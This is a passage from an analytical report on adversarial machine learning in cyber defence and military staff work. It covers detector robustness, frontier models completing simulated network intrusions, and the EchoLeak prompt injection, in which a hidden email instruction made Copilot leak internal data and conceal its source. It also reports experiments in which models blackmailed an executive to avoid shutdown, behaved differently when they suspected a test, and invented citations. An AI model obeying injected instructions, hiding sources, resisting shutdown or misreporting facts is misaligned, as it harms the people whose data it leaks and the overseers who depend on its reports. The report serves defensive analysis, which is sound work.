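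A detector hardened against disguised malware may miss more undisguised malware. Missing either kind lets attackers in, so cyber defenders do not have the option open to the makers of a self-driving car, who might accept some risk of deception in return for fewer ordinary crashes if they think an attack is unlikely.

Hoffman's most direct evidence comes from two cases. When Carlos Novo and Ricardo Morla trained a detector on disguised malware traffic, it became better at spotting disguised traffic but worse at spotting undisguised malware traffic. Microsoft's antivirus service uses some models that count only signs of malice, so an attacker cannot lower a file's score by adding harmless-looking material. These models have a significantly lower overall detection rate than an unrestricted model, so Microsoft runs them alongside other defences.

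A third case shows that an accurate product can still be fragile. In 2019, researchers found that a machine-learning antivirus engine strongly associated certain character sequences with harmless files and let through malware that contained them.

Hoffman acknowledged that few studies of robustness dealt with cyber security. The two cases also compare models of the same generation, so they do not show that a newer model with better training data must give up accuracy to gain robustness. A 2026 test suggests that it need not.

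### Recent tests of malware detectors

In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček (2026) used five existing tools to alter tens of thousands of malicious Windows files. Their main target was EMBER, a common benchmark detector trained on data from 2018. After alteration, 98.4 percent of the 18,750 files that EMBER had detected in one collection evaded it, as did 92.2 percent of the 25,204 it had detected in a second. The researchers could run several tools on each file and keep the best result, so these rates include the benefit of repeated attempts.

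These results are weak evidence about current products. EMBER detected only 42.1 percent of the first collection even before alteration. Its 2024 successor detected 97.6 percent, and the tools were much less successful against it. Most of ten leading commercial antivirus products also resisted the altered files, although some less prominent products were highly vulnerable. The team did not check that the altered files still ran, so some of those that evaded detection may be useless to an attacker.

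Ponte and colleagues attacked a three-stage malware-detection system with altered versions of 700 malware samples. They compared 37 versions of the system and varied how much the attacker knew. In the most robust version, signatures alone stopped about 75 percent of attacks when the attacker did not know them, but only about 25 percent when the attacker did. The 75 percent figure changed little when the attacker had stolen the second stage's model but not the signatures. But signatures are often stored on users' own computers, where an attacker can extract them.

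The most robust version was slow, averaging at least 4 seconds per file, because it sent almost every harmless program to the sandbox. Other versions were about ten times faster because they accepted the second stage's classification whenever its model had high confidence. One of the fastest detected about 96 percent of ordinary malware and wrongly flagged about 1 percent of harmless programs, but its third stage stopped almost none of the altered malware that had passed the first two. A buyer who tested only with ordinary malware could easily choose that version.

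### Recent tests of intrusion detectors

Zaro trained two detectors that combine many decision trees and two neural networks on a public collection of network traffic, and set each to flag 1 percent of harmless flows. Zaro then altered the features of known attacks, at most roughly doubling a typical feature. The detectors still caught between 90.9 and 99.7 percent of the altered attacks.

Next, Zaro retrained each detector with one family of attacks left out, such as botnets or password guessing, and tested it on that family.

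| Detector | Known attacks detected | Attacks from an unseen family detected (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest (trees) | 100.0% | 76.2% |
| XGBoost (trees) | 100.0% | 40.2% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 25.8% |
| Transformer | 99.9% | 22.8% |

Zaro had planned to use altered attacks as a stand-in for new ones but dropped the plan after seeing these results. Detectors trained only on harmless traffic, which should in principle notice anything unusual, did not close the gap. A state that builds its own tools may therefore not need adversarial machine learning, because a new type of attack could get through without disguise. Both tests changed numbers in a table of recorded data rather than live traffic, so the exact rates may not hold on a working network.

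*Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (Alatawi, 2026) tested eight ways of disguising attack traffic against fifteen detectors. On average, 41 percent of the disguised attacks passed as normal. A group of models trained partly on disguised examples cut this to 3 percent. The group also scored 0.98 on an index that measures both accuracy and resistance to evasion, so it apparently lost little accuracy.

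This is evidence against a severe trade-off, but the test was fairly easy. Alatawi computed the disguises on a substitute model, not on the improved defence. Attackers who study a defence usually do better. Hoffman describes a 2020 study in which researchers defeated all 13 published defences they examined, even though the designers had tested each one against repeated attacks.

### False alarms on purpose

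An attacker may deliberately trigger a detector to overwhelm the analysts who check its alerts. Suppose a team can examine 500 alerts a day and normally receives 400. If an attacker provokes another 4,600, the team can examine only a tenth of the total, and a real intrusion may be among the rest. The analysts might also switch off the rule that produces most of the false alerts, which would give the attacker an unmonitored way in.

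The damage is more direct when software responds automatically, for example by locking an account or disconnecting a server. Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026), in *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, warn that attackers can manipulate the signals sent to monitoring software so that automated defences treat harmless behaviour as malicious. The defences then shut down the service that the attackers wanted to stop.

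Military logistics would be a tempting target. At the start of a war, orders for fuel, ammunition and spare parts surge, and staff log in from new places at odd hours. A behaviour model trained in peacetime might lock some of these staff out even without an attack. An enemy with a foothold in the network could make a depot's server look infected on the day a brigade needs ammunition, and soldiers could die because the delivery did not arrive. None of the studies described here tested such an attack on a military network.

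Many military aircraft and some ground vehicles use MIL-STD-1553, a data bus designed in the 1970s, to carry messages between computers, sensors and weapons. The bus does not verify who sent a message, so an enemy who gains access to it, perhaps through a tampered part or a maintenance laptop, could send false ones. Maathuis and Cools list a dataset that researchers use to develop defences for this bus.

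A detector on the bus could notice messages that arrive at the wrong time or from the wrong place, but blocking them is risky because some may be legitimate. If the bus carried 1,000 messages a second and the detector wrongly flagged one in a million, it would raise 3.6 false alarms an hour. If each one disconnected a device, the crew could lose a navigation computer or an altitude sensor in flight, which could be far more dangerous than an office losing a laptop for an hour. On a vehicle, it is usually safer for the detector to warn the crew and record the event than to block anything.

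### Attackers that use AI

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, according to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which estimated that people would need 20 hours for the task.

Eight months later, two OpenAI models beat a much harder network called Zero Energy in every completed run, as AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports. This network had stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, and that its quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

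The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The test therefore shows that a model can find its way through a well-protected network, but not that it can do so unnoticed.

The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on 22 short tasks covering evasion, network attack and the discovery of software flaws. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 20 of them at least once. On longer challenges with real software and hardware, it solved 39 percent of the hard ones, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the top category.

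Capable AI lets attackers repeat their attempts cheaply. Even at $200 a run, 60 attempts on a network would cost $12,000, a trivial sum for a state. A model could also write each variant of a malicious program from scratch instead of making small changes to one original. The variants would then have less in common, which would move the attacker's chances closer to the 95 percent in the formula.

Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns that defenders also have AI but cannot yet use it as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). One likely reason, which Hoffman gave in 2021, is that an attacker often needs a tool to work only once, while a defender needs one that works reliably as conditions change.

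So far, attackers have mostly used AI to do familiar things faster. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC saw a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026, but that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. That summer, models from four companies reached real systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. An intruder who logs in with a valid password may never send a malicious file for a malware scanner to examine, so the defence depends on models of user behaviour. The NCSC responded to AISI's result the day it was published with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which warns that progress in AI changes the risk for every organisation.

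### Which defences help?

Layered detection is the best supported of the usual remedies, but calculations that assume the layers fail independently exaggerate its value. On that assumption, three layers that each missed 20 percent of attacks would together miss only 0.8 percent. In Ponte's tests, however, the third stage rarely stopped altered files that had fooled the second. Layers should do better if they examine different things, such as a file, the traffic it causes and the behaviour of the account that opened it. An enemy can also try to overload the slowest layer. The sandbox in these tests needed about 8 seconds per file, so one copy could process fewer than 11,000 files a day.

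Human approval makes most sense for responses that would do serious harm if the alarm were false. Software can safely require a user to log in again, but a person should decide whether to disconnect a depot. Zhang, Goel and Ahmad designed a system in which one model proposes a response, a more cautious one challenges it, and uncertain cases go to a person. The system wrongly flagged 1.8 percent of harmless events, compared with 8.4 to 11.2 percent for three earlier systems, and its precision was 99.7 percent.

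As with the target detector described earlier, that precision would fall sharply where real threats are rare. The published figures imply that roughly 85 percent of the test events were attacks. If only one event in a thousand were an attack, precision would be about 5 percent.

Waiting ten minutes for approval may matter less than it seems, since that is about 3 percent of GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run. A defender could lose much more in that time if the intruder had already reached the last step, so commanders might authorise some drastic responses in advance for a few critical systems. The people who approve responses also need protection from floods of false alarms, or they will start to approve everything.

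Detectors need frequent retraining because they quickly become less accurate. Zaro trained three of the detectors on the earlier part of a five-day collection and tested them on the later part. Their false-positive rates rose from the intended 1 percent to between 1.4 and 1.6 percent. The share of altered attacks that the convolutional network detected fell from 91 to 80 percent.

But each round of retraining also gives attackers a chance to poison the model. In Košťál and Jureček's experiment, mislabelled samples that made up 0.5 percent of the training data raised the evasion rate from 26.1 to 92.8 percent. An intruder could also increase activity slowly, so that a model that keeps learning comes to treat it as normal. Before deploying a new version, developers should test it on a fixed set of verified attacks and harmless files, and keep the old version ready in case the new one fails.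 The test set should include attack families left out of training, because all four of Zaro's detectors would have scored nearly perfectly in a test on familiar attacks.

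## What can go wrong when language models do staff and administrative work?

A language model that does office work can leak documents to an enemy or put a false statement into a record that planners later use to choose a target or a weapon. Researchers demonstrated such a leak in a widely used commercial product in 2025. The evidence on false records comes from experiments and from reasoning about how headquarters work, not from a known case of an enemy planting one through a language model.

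### What armed forces use them for

In December 2025, the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, its platform for commercial language models, with Google's Gemini. It added ChatGPT and Grok in August 2026. By September, 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the platform, and about 500,000 used it almost every day, according to *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026). Only about 80,000 personnel used any generative AI when the second Trump administration began.

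Other official counts differ. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that in June the Pentagon's technology chief said 1.5 million people were using AI "every day". *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gives a weekly figure higher than the total number of people who had supposedly ever used the platform. The count of half a million near-daily users is the most informative, because it separates people who rely on the models from people who have tried them once.

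Much of the work is routine. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) describes one use. In June, the Pentagon moved its tool for searching official policies to the platform, where it said staff had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents. The military version of ChatGPT is allowed to handle controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret, according to *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (Oliverio, 2026). Contract bids, personnel files and papers for security vetting often fall into that category, but the published figures don't show how many people use the models for them. The Pentagon plans to put the same kind of model on its secret and top-secret networks.

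*Off Target* (2026), a paper from the Washington research institute CNAS, reports that China's armed forces have also been looking to integrate language models across their command and intelligence systems, but it gives no number of users.

### Why a model may obey the wrong text

Prompt injection works because a language model receives its orders and its reading matter in the same stream of text. When a clerk asks an assistant to summarise the week's messages, the software joins three things together: the developer's standing instructions (S), the clerk's question (Q) and the documents it has retrieved (D). The model then repeatedly estimates

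P(next token | S + Q + D),

where the plus signs simply mean that one text follows another. Nothing in this calculation marks S as something to obey and D as something only to read. Training makes a model more likely to follow the developer than a stranger's email, but that is a tendency and not a barrier.

Databases once had a similar weakness, called SQL injection, in which someone typed a command into a web form and the database ran it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the data separately. Britain's NCSC argues that language models have no equivalent safeguard, because the technology "inherently does not distinguish between the two". It compares a model to a confused deputy, an official who is talked into misusing their authority by an outsider. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* quotes the agency's conclusion that the problem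 may never be completely solved.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that searches an employee's mail and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a flaw, which they called EchoLeak, that let a single email make Copilot send internal data to an outsider. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs how it worked.

The attacker sent an employee an email containing instructions meant for Copilot, worded like ordinary business correspondence. When the employee later asked Copilot a question about work, it retrieved the email along with genuine internal documents and followed the instructions. Its answer included an image link whose address contained sensitive details from the documents. The program displaying the answer fetched the image automatically, as such programs usually do, sending the details to the attacker. The employee did not have to open the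 email or click on anything.

Among Microsoft's protections were a filter that looked for injected instructions, another that removed links to outside sites, and a control that allowed images only from approved sources. The researchers found a way past all three. The email also told Copilot not to mention the email, so the employee had no sign that an outsider had influenced the answer.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and disclosed it in June. Customers did not have to do anything, SecurityWeek reported, and there was no sign that anyone had used the flaw against a real victim. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis*, Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, but its score in the US National Vulnerability Database was 7.5. The same paper describes ShadowLeak, a related flaw in a ChatGPT research tool that OpenAI fixed in August 2025. Data stolen through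 ShadowLeak left from OpenAI's servers rather than the user's computer, so an employer monitoring its own network could have missed the theft.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection extracting data from a working product. That fairly describes what the researchers achieved, but the attack was a demonstration with no known victims. The fix blocked one route by which data could leave but did not change how the model reads text.

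A secret military network with no connection to the internet would have stopped the last step, because the request for the image could not have reached the attacker. But injected text could still change what the assistant writes. Intelligence staff are unusually exposed to this because their job is to read what the enemy has written, including captured files, intercepted messages and social media posts. If analysts bring this material onto the network, an enemy can get injected text to the assistant without breaking in.

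### Government warnings in 2026

Government agencies have started to treat this as a present risk. In May 2026, six cyber agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, including the US National Security Agency, published joint guidance on AI agents. CISA (2026), the US civilian agency in the group, listed unclear accountability and agents gaining more access than they should have among the dangers.

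The US Army has the same worry about its own projects. One of them, Griffin, is meant to give agents data from the Army's network sensors and let them take defensive action automatically. An Army official quoted in *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (Lawrence, 2026) said that if adversaries attacked vulnerable agents, "now we're exposed". *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in October senators from both parties proposed new reporting requirements for large AI contractors. None of these warnings and proposals describes a successful prompt injection against a defence system.

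### From a supply record to a strike

An error in staff work could plausibly begin with supply data. American artillery units report their fuel, ammunition and maintenance needs for the next one to three days, and these reports have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate, according to *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The study proposes feeding the reports into Maven, which already holds target data.

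Suppose an AI assistant turns one battery's report into a database entry and records 4 small guided rockets instead of 40. The cause could be an ordinary mistake or an instruction hidden in a message the assistant was processing. The planning software then calculates that the battery has too few rockets for the next day and recommends an aircraft with a larger bomb instead.

If the rocket endangers people within 30 metres and the bomb endangers people within 90, the bomb covers nine times the area. With one bystander for every 1,000 square metres, the bomb would put about 25 people at risk and the rocket about 3. A reviewer would see a correct description of the bomb and a correct estimate of the danger to civilians. The reviewer would weigh that danger against letting the target escape, without knowing that a safer weapon was available.

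A manipulated intelligence summary could affect the choice of target. An enemy might plant a document that makes an assistant describe a farm as a command post. An analyst copies the description into a target record, a second assistant uses the record to write a briefing, and the targeting software cites both. The commander sees three items that agree, but all three repeat one summary. If that summary has a 10 percent chance of being wrong in this way, there is also a 10 percent chance that all three items are wrong. Three independent judgements with the same error rate would all be wrong in only 1 in 1,000 cases.

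Staff work can go wrong without AI. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe how American air planners keep target lists in spreadsheets and slides, with different copies at different headquarters. If planners move a site from the target list to the no-strike list after receiving new information, someone working from an old copy may still plan an attack on it. A language model speeds up this process and gives an enemy another way to influence the records.

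### Why office errors get less review

Military lawyers and commanders review a proposed strike because they know it may kill people, but no lawyer is brought in to check an ammunition count. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), that the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not cover software that only analyses intelligence or recommends targets. A program that summarises supply reports is even further removed from the weapon than that software.

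There is also too much office work to check closely. If each of GenAI.mil's half a million regular users accepted one summary a day, and one in 1,000 contained a serious error, the department would accept 500 serious errors a day. Most would be harmless, but staff could not easily tell which ones would cause harm.

Staff can reverse many of these errors, provided they find them before someone acts on them.

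| Error | How it might come to light | Can staff reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong figure in a draft report | An editor checks the source | Yes |
| Security clearance wrongly refused | The applicant appeals | Mostly, though the post may stay empty for months |
| Security clearance wrongly granted | Perhaps never | They can withdraw it, but the person remembers what they read |
| Ammunition sent to the wrong unit | The right unit runs short | The load can be moved, but the lost time may cost lives |
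| Internal document leaked | Perhaps never | No |
| Wrong building struck | Reports from the site | No |

Correcting a shared record also requires someone with the authority to do it. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the Pentagon declined in November to confirm who was running the Maven programme. The website of the responsible office, newly renamed the Super Intelligence Office, listed only its two most senior officials. A unit may still know whom to call through internal channels, but outside suppliers and Congress are less likely to find out.

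### Manipulated, misaligned or simply trusted too much?

When a language model's summary understates the danger to civilians, readers cannot tell why from the text alone. An enemy may have hidden an instruction in a source document, or the model may have learned to write what its users like to read. The IAPS memo distinguishes between these causes and also covers failures by the people using the software.

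| Failure | Does it need an enemy? | Example | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned or backdoored model | Yes | A model passes its tests, then recommends attacking allied forces when a trigger appears | Laboratory |
| Manipulated inputs | Yes | False sensor data lead to a wrong identification | Laboratory, and demonstrations on commercial products |
| Specification gaming | No | A model rewarded for confirmed targets prefers minor ones that are easy to confirm | Laboratory, including tests that resemble ordinary use |
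| Goal misgeneralisation | No | A model trained to follow doctrine fails against irregular tactics | Laboratory |
| Sycophancy | No | A model plays down civilian harm that would complicate a mission | Laboratory |
| Bias towards escalation | No | A model under time pressure recommends a more aggressive response | Simulated nuclear crises |
| Automation bias | No | Staff accept a recommendation without checking it | Experiments and accounts of real strikes |

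The technical failures the memo describes have appeared in experiments on frontier models, but Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue only that they could plausibly occur in military operations. The best field evidence is of people trusting systems too much. The British inquiry found this problem in the Patriot crews' training, and some staff reportedly trusted Maven too much before the Minab strike.

CNAS explains why misalignment should be treated separately from enemy action and unreliability. Making an unreliable model more capable usually helps, but a more capable model with the wrong aim may pursue that aim more effectively. Testing can also miss a wrong aim that happens to produce the right behaviour during the tests. In one experiment, a program learned to run to the right-hand end of a game level, where there was always a coin. When researchers moved the coin, the program ignored it and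 kept running right.

In an experiment closer to staff work, Anthropic gave leading models access to email in a simulated company, where they found evidence of an executive's affair and news that they faced being shut down. The models regularly used the affair for blackmail. Critics called the set-up unrealistic, and CNAS accepts that misbehaviour has so far been more severe in experiments than in actual use.

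But a good test result may also be misleading. In some of these tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of suspecting a test more than 80 percent of the time, compared with less than 10 percent for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the model associated with that suspicion, the model misbehaved more. CNAS also cites milder failures in conversations resembling real use, where OpenAI's GPT-5 sometimes presented facts and citations that its written reasoning showed were invented. These are 2025 models, so the exact rates are a poor guide to the models now on GenAI.mil. But an invented citation in an intelligence summary would do as much damage as one planted by an enemy.

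CNAS discusses backdoors under misalignment because researchers plant them to study whether safety training can remove hidden behaviour. But if an enemy planted one in a military system, security staff would also have to find out how the enemy got in. A simple way to help trace a bad summary is to run the model again without the suspect document. If the error disappears, something in that document caused it.

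### The case for using more AI

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco argue that armed forces should use AI for far more than targeting. They start with the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, where 20 people using Maven did targeting work in 2022 that had taken 2,000 people in Iraq in 2003. Other technology and procedures also changed over those 19 years, so AI probably does not account for the whole reduction. Even a much smaller reduction would be valuable to a headquarters short of staff.

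Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco see room for similar savings in ammunition supply and in planning air strikes. The American air-planning cycle takes 72 hours, a timeline that dates from the Vietnam War, and planners lock the target list 36 hours before the first flights. Software could work out how one change affects every aircraft, crew and tanker in the plan. They estimate that assigning aircraft to missions, which now takes 12 to 18 hours, might take only a few. A single shared record would also remove the outdated copies that can put a protected site back on a target list.

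Most of this work does not require a language model. The proposed scheduling methods are the kind that delivery companies use to plan routes. They process numbers and do not read messages, so nobody can inject a prompt into them. Language models would do narrow jobs, such as preparing versions of an order that allies are allowed to see. A false number could still produce a bad schedule, and a shared database would deliver that number to every headquarters at once, whereas a mistake in a spreadsheet reaches only those who have that copy.

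The study also warns that officers may stop checking information because they assume the software has already done so, and that leaders may conclude that decisions need fewer people and less time. According to the study, the effect on civilians will probably depend largely on how well the systems are implemented and how well people oversee them. The proposed systems do not yet exist, so there are no results to test that prediction.

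### Which safeguards work?

Limiting what a model can read and send is the best protection against leaks. The EchoLeak attack needed an assistant that could read an outsider's message, read internal files and trigger a request that left the network. Removing any one of these abilities would have stopped the attack. Software outside the model has to enforce the limits, because an attacker who can trick a model into leaking a file can also trick it into ignoring a rule against leaks.

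Reddy and Gujral also suggest putting labels around outside text and instructing the model never to obey anything between them. This probably helps, but the NCSC's objection still applies, because the labels are also text and the model may not follow them. Strict limits also make models less useful. The Record cites the designer of one proposed solution, who admitted that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". CNAS expects pressure to give models more access, since a more capable model becomes more useful with each additional database it can open. CNAS also quotes the Pentagon's AI strategy, which states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

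Restricting an assistant's permissions does little to prevent a false summary, because an assistant that summarises enemy documents has to read them. Tracing each statement to its source helps. The software that retrieves documents should keep this record, not the model, since EchoLeak's email told Copilot to leave out the source. A good trace would show the commander in the earlier example that all three items about the farm came from one captured file. It would not show that the file was false, and a wrong ammunition count would trace back to a genuine entry.

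To catch that error, someone has to check a source it has not affected, for example by telephoning the battery and asking how many rockets it has. A second language model that reads the same documents is a poor substitute, because the same hidden instruction may work on both models.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways want people to review every AI-generated target at every stage of the process. In one campaign, Maven suggested about 1,000 targets in a day. Spending 15 minutes on each target at each of four stages would take 1,000 hours, or 125 eight-hour shifts. A headquarters that had really cut its targeting staff from 2,000 to 20 could add enough people to do this and still keep most of the reduction.

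## Has an enemy ever done this in war?

In war, armies have used deception that seems aimed at AI, but there is no public evidence that anyone has successfully used a computed attack against a military model on a battlefield. *The Risk and Opportunity of Adversarial Example in Military Field* (Chen, 2022) described military attempts at such attacks as preliminary. When DARPA set up its SABER programme in 2025, it said that nobody had demonstrated these "theoretical" attacks in operational settings, and that the risk to battlefield systems therefore remained largely unknown.

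The main new public case since then is a set of Russian trucks with bold white stripes, which appeared in photographs in late May 2026. The stripes suggest that soldiers now try to confuse AI, but nobody has published evidence that they worked or that anyone used an AI model to calculate the pattern.

The record on poisoning is similar. INSS (2026), an Israeli research institute, presents four prominent real-world cases: Microsoft's chatbot Tay, attacks on Wikipedia and the LAION image collection, the Pravda network of pro-Russian websites, and a study of the drug warfarin. None of them involved a fielded military system. The Pravda network comes closest, because INSS classes it as state-level poisoning of AI and Wikipedia.

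### What would secrecy hide?

A lack of reports is better evidence against the use of some attacks than others. A pattern on a vehicle has to be visible to work, and people photograph odd-looking vehicles, but poisoned training data can't be spotted that way.

Suppose an analyst starts with a probability p that some army has used a certain kind of attack, and believes that its use would have become public with probability r. If nothing has become public, the probability falls to:

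p × (1 − r) / (1 − p × r).

Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that an enemy has used a given kind of attack. If there is an 80 percent chance that such an attack would become known, which might be true of a garish printed pattern, the lack of known cases lowers the probability that it has happened to 17 percent. If the chance of it becoming known is only 10 percent, which might be true of poisoning, the probability falls only to 47 percent. These inputs are guesses, but they show why the lack of known cases is weak evidence against poisoning.

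Attackers have good reason to keep their attacks secret. *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), published by the Lieber Institute at the US Military Academy at West Point, argues that the United States should poison its adversaries' AI through covert action. This proposal doesn't show that such an operation exists, but a successful one would be designed to stay secret.

Even the victim may not know whether an enemy caused an AI failure. Kunertova (2026) warns in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* that foreign interference with complex AI systems is hard to tell apart from ordinary failure. Nobody has publicly linked the Minab or Barisha strikes to enemy deception.

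Ukraine, at least, has had the means to compute an attack, because the unencrypted software from the Zaporizhzhia drone gave Ukrainian engineers something close to white-box access to the model. If they have used it to design a pattern that fools the model, they have reason to keep that secret, since announcing it would prompt Russia to retrain the model.

### How the known cases compare

The clearest evidence that adversarial machine learning works in war would be an attack computed against a known model. Deception based on guessing what will confuse machine-vision software is weaker evidence. Decoys and jamming that would also work against people reveal the least about AI, although they may do the most military damage.

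| Case | Type | Used in war? | Public evidence that it fooled AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's printed patches | Computed attack | No, an experiment | Slight effect, only at low height |
| Stripes on Russian trucks | Aimed at machine vision | Yes | None |
| Tyres on Russian bombers | Probably aimed at machine vision | Yes | An official's remark about models in general |
| Marines approaching a robot | Aimed at machine vision | No, a test | All eight went undetected |
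| Decoy vehicles in Ukraine | Fools people and machines | Yes | They drew missiles, but AI's part is unknown |
| Jamming of drones in Ukraine | Blocks the pilot's link | Yes | None, because it need not deceive a model |

### Tyres on bombers

In August 2023, satellite images showed tyres on the wings and fuselage of Tu-95 bombers at Engels-2, a Russian air base about 300 miles (480 kilometres) from Ukraine. Some observers thought the tyres were meant to protect the aircraft from drones. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* favours the explanation that they were meant to confuse missiles such as the Storm Shadow, which Ukraine had recently acquired. These missiles find their targets at the end of the flight by comparing an infrared image with stored ones, and tyres would change the aircraft's outline.

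In September 2024, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, used the tyres as an example, saying that with tyres on top of the wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty" recognising a plane. Her remark about how models behave doesn't establish what Russian commanders intended, although The War Zone treats it as confirmation of Russia's purpose. She also gave no example of a missile that missed a bomber. The tyres might defeat a missile without defeating machine learning, because a seeker can match images without using a model that learned from examples.

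Moore was mainly concerned with how quickly models can be retrained. She complained that if engineers need six months to teach a model about tyres, the enemy can put something else on the wings the next day. As a rough rule, the share of time the model fails is the retraining time divided by the time between the enemy's changes, up to 100 percent. If the enemy changes the covering every 30 days and engineers need 10 days to respond, the model fails a third of the time. If they need six months, it fails all the time. Moore wanted the people who use the models to be able to label new images and start the retraining themselves.

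Russia has also painted outlines of Tu-95s on the tarmac at the Engels-2 air base, probably to draw missiles away from the real aircraft. A missile drawn to an outline there would hit concrete, but similar decoys near a town could be far more dangerous.

### Striped trucks

The trucks are Urals and KAMAZes, heavy models that supply the Russian front. *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) describes two patterns, zebra-like stripes and swirling leaf shapes, which cover even the wheels. The patterns resemble the "dazzle" paint that Britain's navy adopted in 1917 to make it harder for submarine crews to judge a ship's course and speed.

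The evidence of intent is better for the paint than for the tyres. Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in 'zebra' camouflage* (2026) reports that a Russian military blogger captioned one photograph "an attempt to confuse the guidance systems of enemy drones". The paint also makes a truck more conspicuous to people, so it makes sense only if the painters expect software to do the searching. Newdick suggests that they hope to escape notice while a drone looks for targets by itself.

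That expectation may be premature. Remote pilots still fly the drones on the battlefield, according to UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), and a pilot could easily spot a zebra-striped lorry. Newdick adds that the paint may not affect infrared cameras, especially at longer wavelengths.

Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the laboratory, explains in *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) that the stripes make a truck look unlike the images used to train the classifier. He expects any one paint job to stop working soon, because engineers can retrain the classifier on thousands of images of striped vehicles. Newdick points out that engineers could even train drones to look for the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. The stripes would then make Russian vehicles easier to find, but the drones would also endanger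 the driver of any civilian lorry with bold markings.

Comparing how often drones hit striped and plain trucks on the same roads would settle whether the paint works, but nobody has published that comparison. If drones hit 40 percent of the plain trucks they came across and 20 percent of the striped ones, a sample of about 80 trucks of each kind would usually reveal the difference.

### Marines in a cardboard box

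The most complete success against machine vision came in a test, with no enemy involved. Marines fooled a system that DARPA's Squad X programme was developing to warn soldiers of people approaching. Paul Scharre, a specialist in military AI, describes the test in his book *Four Battlegrounds*, and Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells his account.

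A squad of US Marines spent six days walking around in front of the detection system so that engineers could collect training data. On the seventh day, the Marines tried to touch the robot undetected, and all eight evaded the system. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, giggling, and one walked holding a stripped fir tree in front of him.

The AI system had learned what a walking person looks like, so the Marines made themselves look different. They did not need its weights or any mathematics, but they had watched the engineers collect the training data, which an enemy usually could not do.

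The result is weak evidence about systems now in use. The model was a prototype with six days of data, and Scharre said the test did not reflect what AI could do by 2023. A sentry watching the same video would have noticed a box moving across open ground. The test is better evidence of how quickly people find a weakness when they have a reason to look for one, since these Marines took about a day.

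### Decoys and jamming

Both sides in Ukraine use physical decoys, and The War Zone judged in 2024 that Ukraine had used more of them than Russia. The Washington Post reported in August 2022 that wooden copies of American HIMARS rocket launchers had drawn at least 10 Russian cruise missiles, according to Ukrainian officials. Russian drones had spotted the copies and passed on their positions. The ruse worked because, from the air, both people and AI models can mistake a wooden launcher for a real one.

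Decoys are harder to counter than stripes. Engineers can train a model to recognize a striped truck, but retraining helps little if a decoy launcher and a real one look the same to the camera. The defender then needs another sensor, or must watch longer to see whether the launcher moves or fires.

Some deception in war targets people and doesn't involve AI. Before an attack near the village of Lyptsi, Ukrainian drones dropped loudspeakers that played recorded Ukrainian voices behind Russian lines, according to *The Future of Deception in War* (2025). Dozens of uncrewed ground vehicles then attacked somewhere else.

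Jamming can also work without deceiving AI. After visiting Ukraine, Scharre (2024) noted in *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence* that both sides jammed the link between drones and their pilots. As more drones steer themselves, an enemy will have more reason to attack the software.

### What Chinese and Russian officers write

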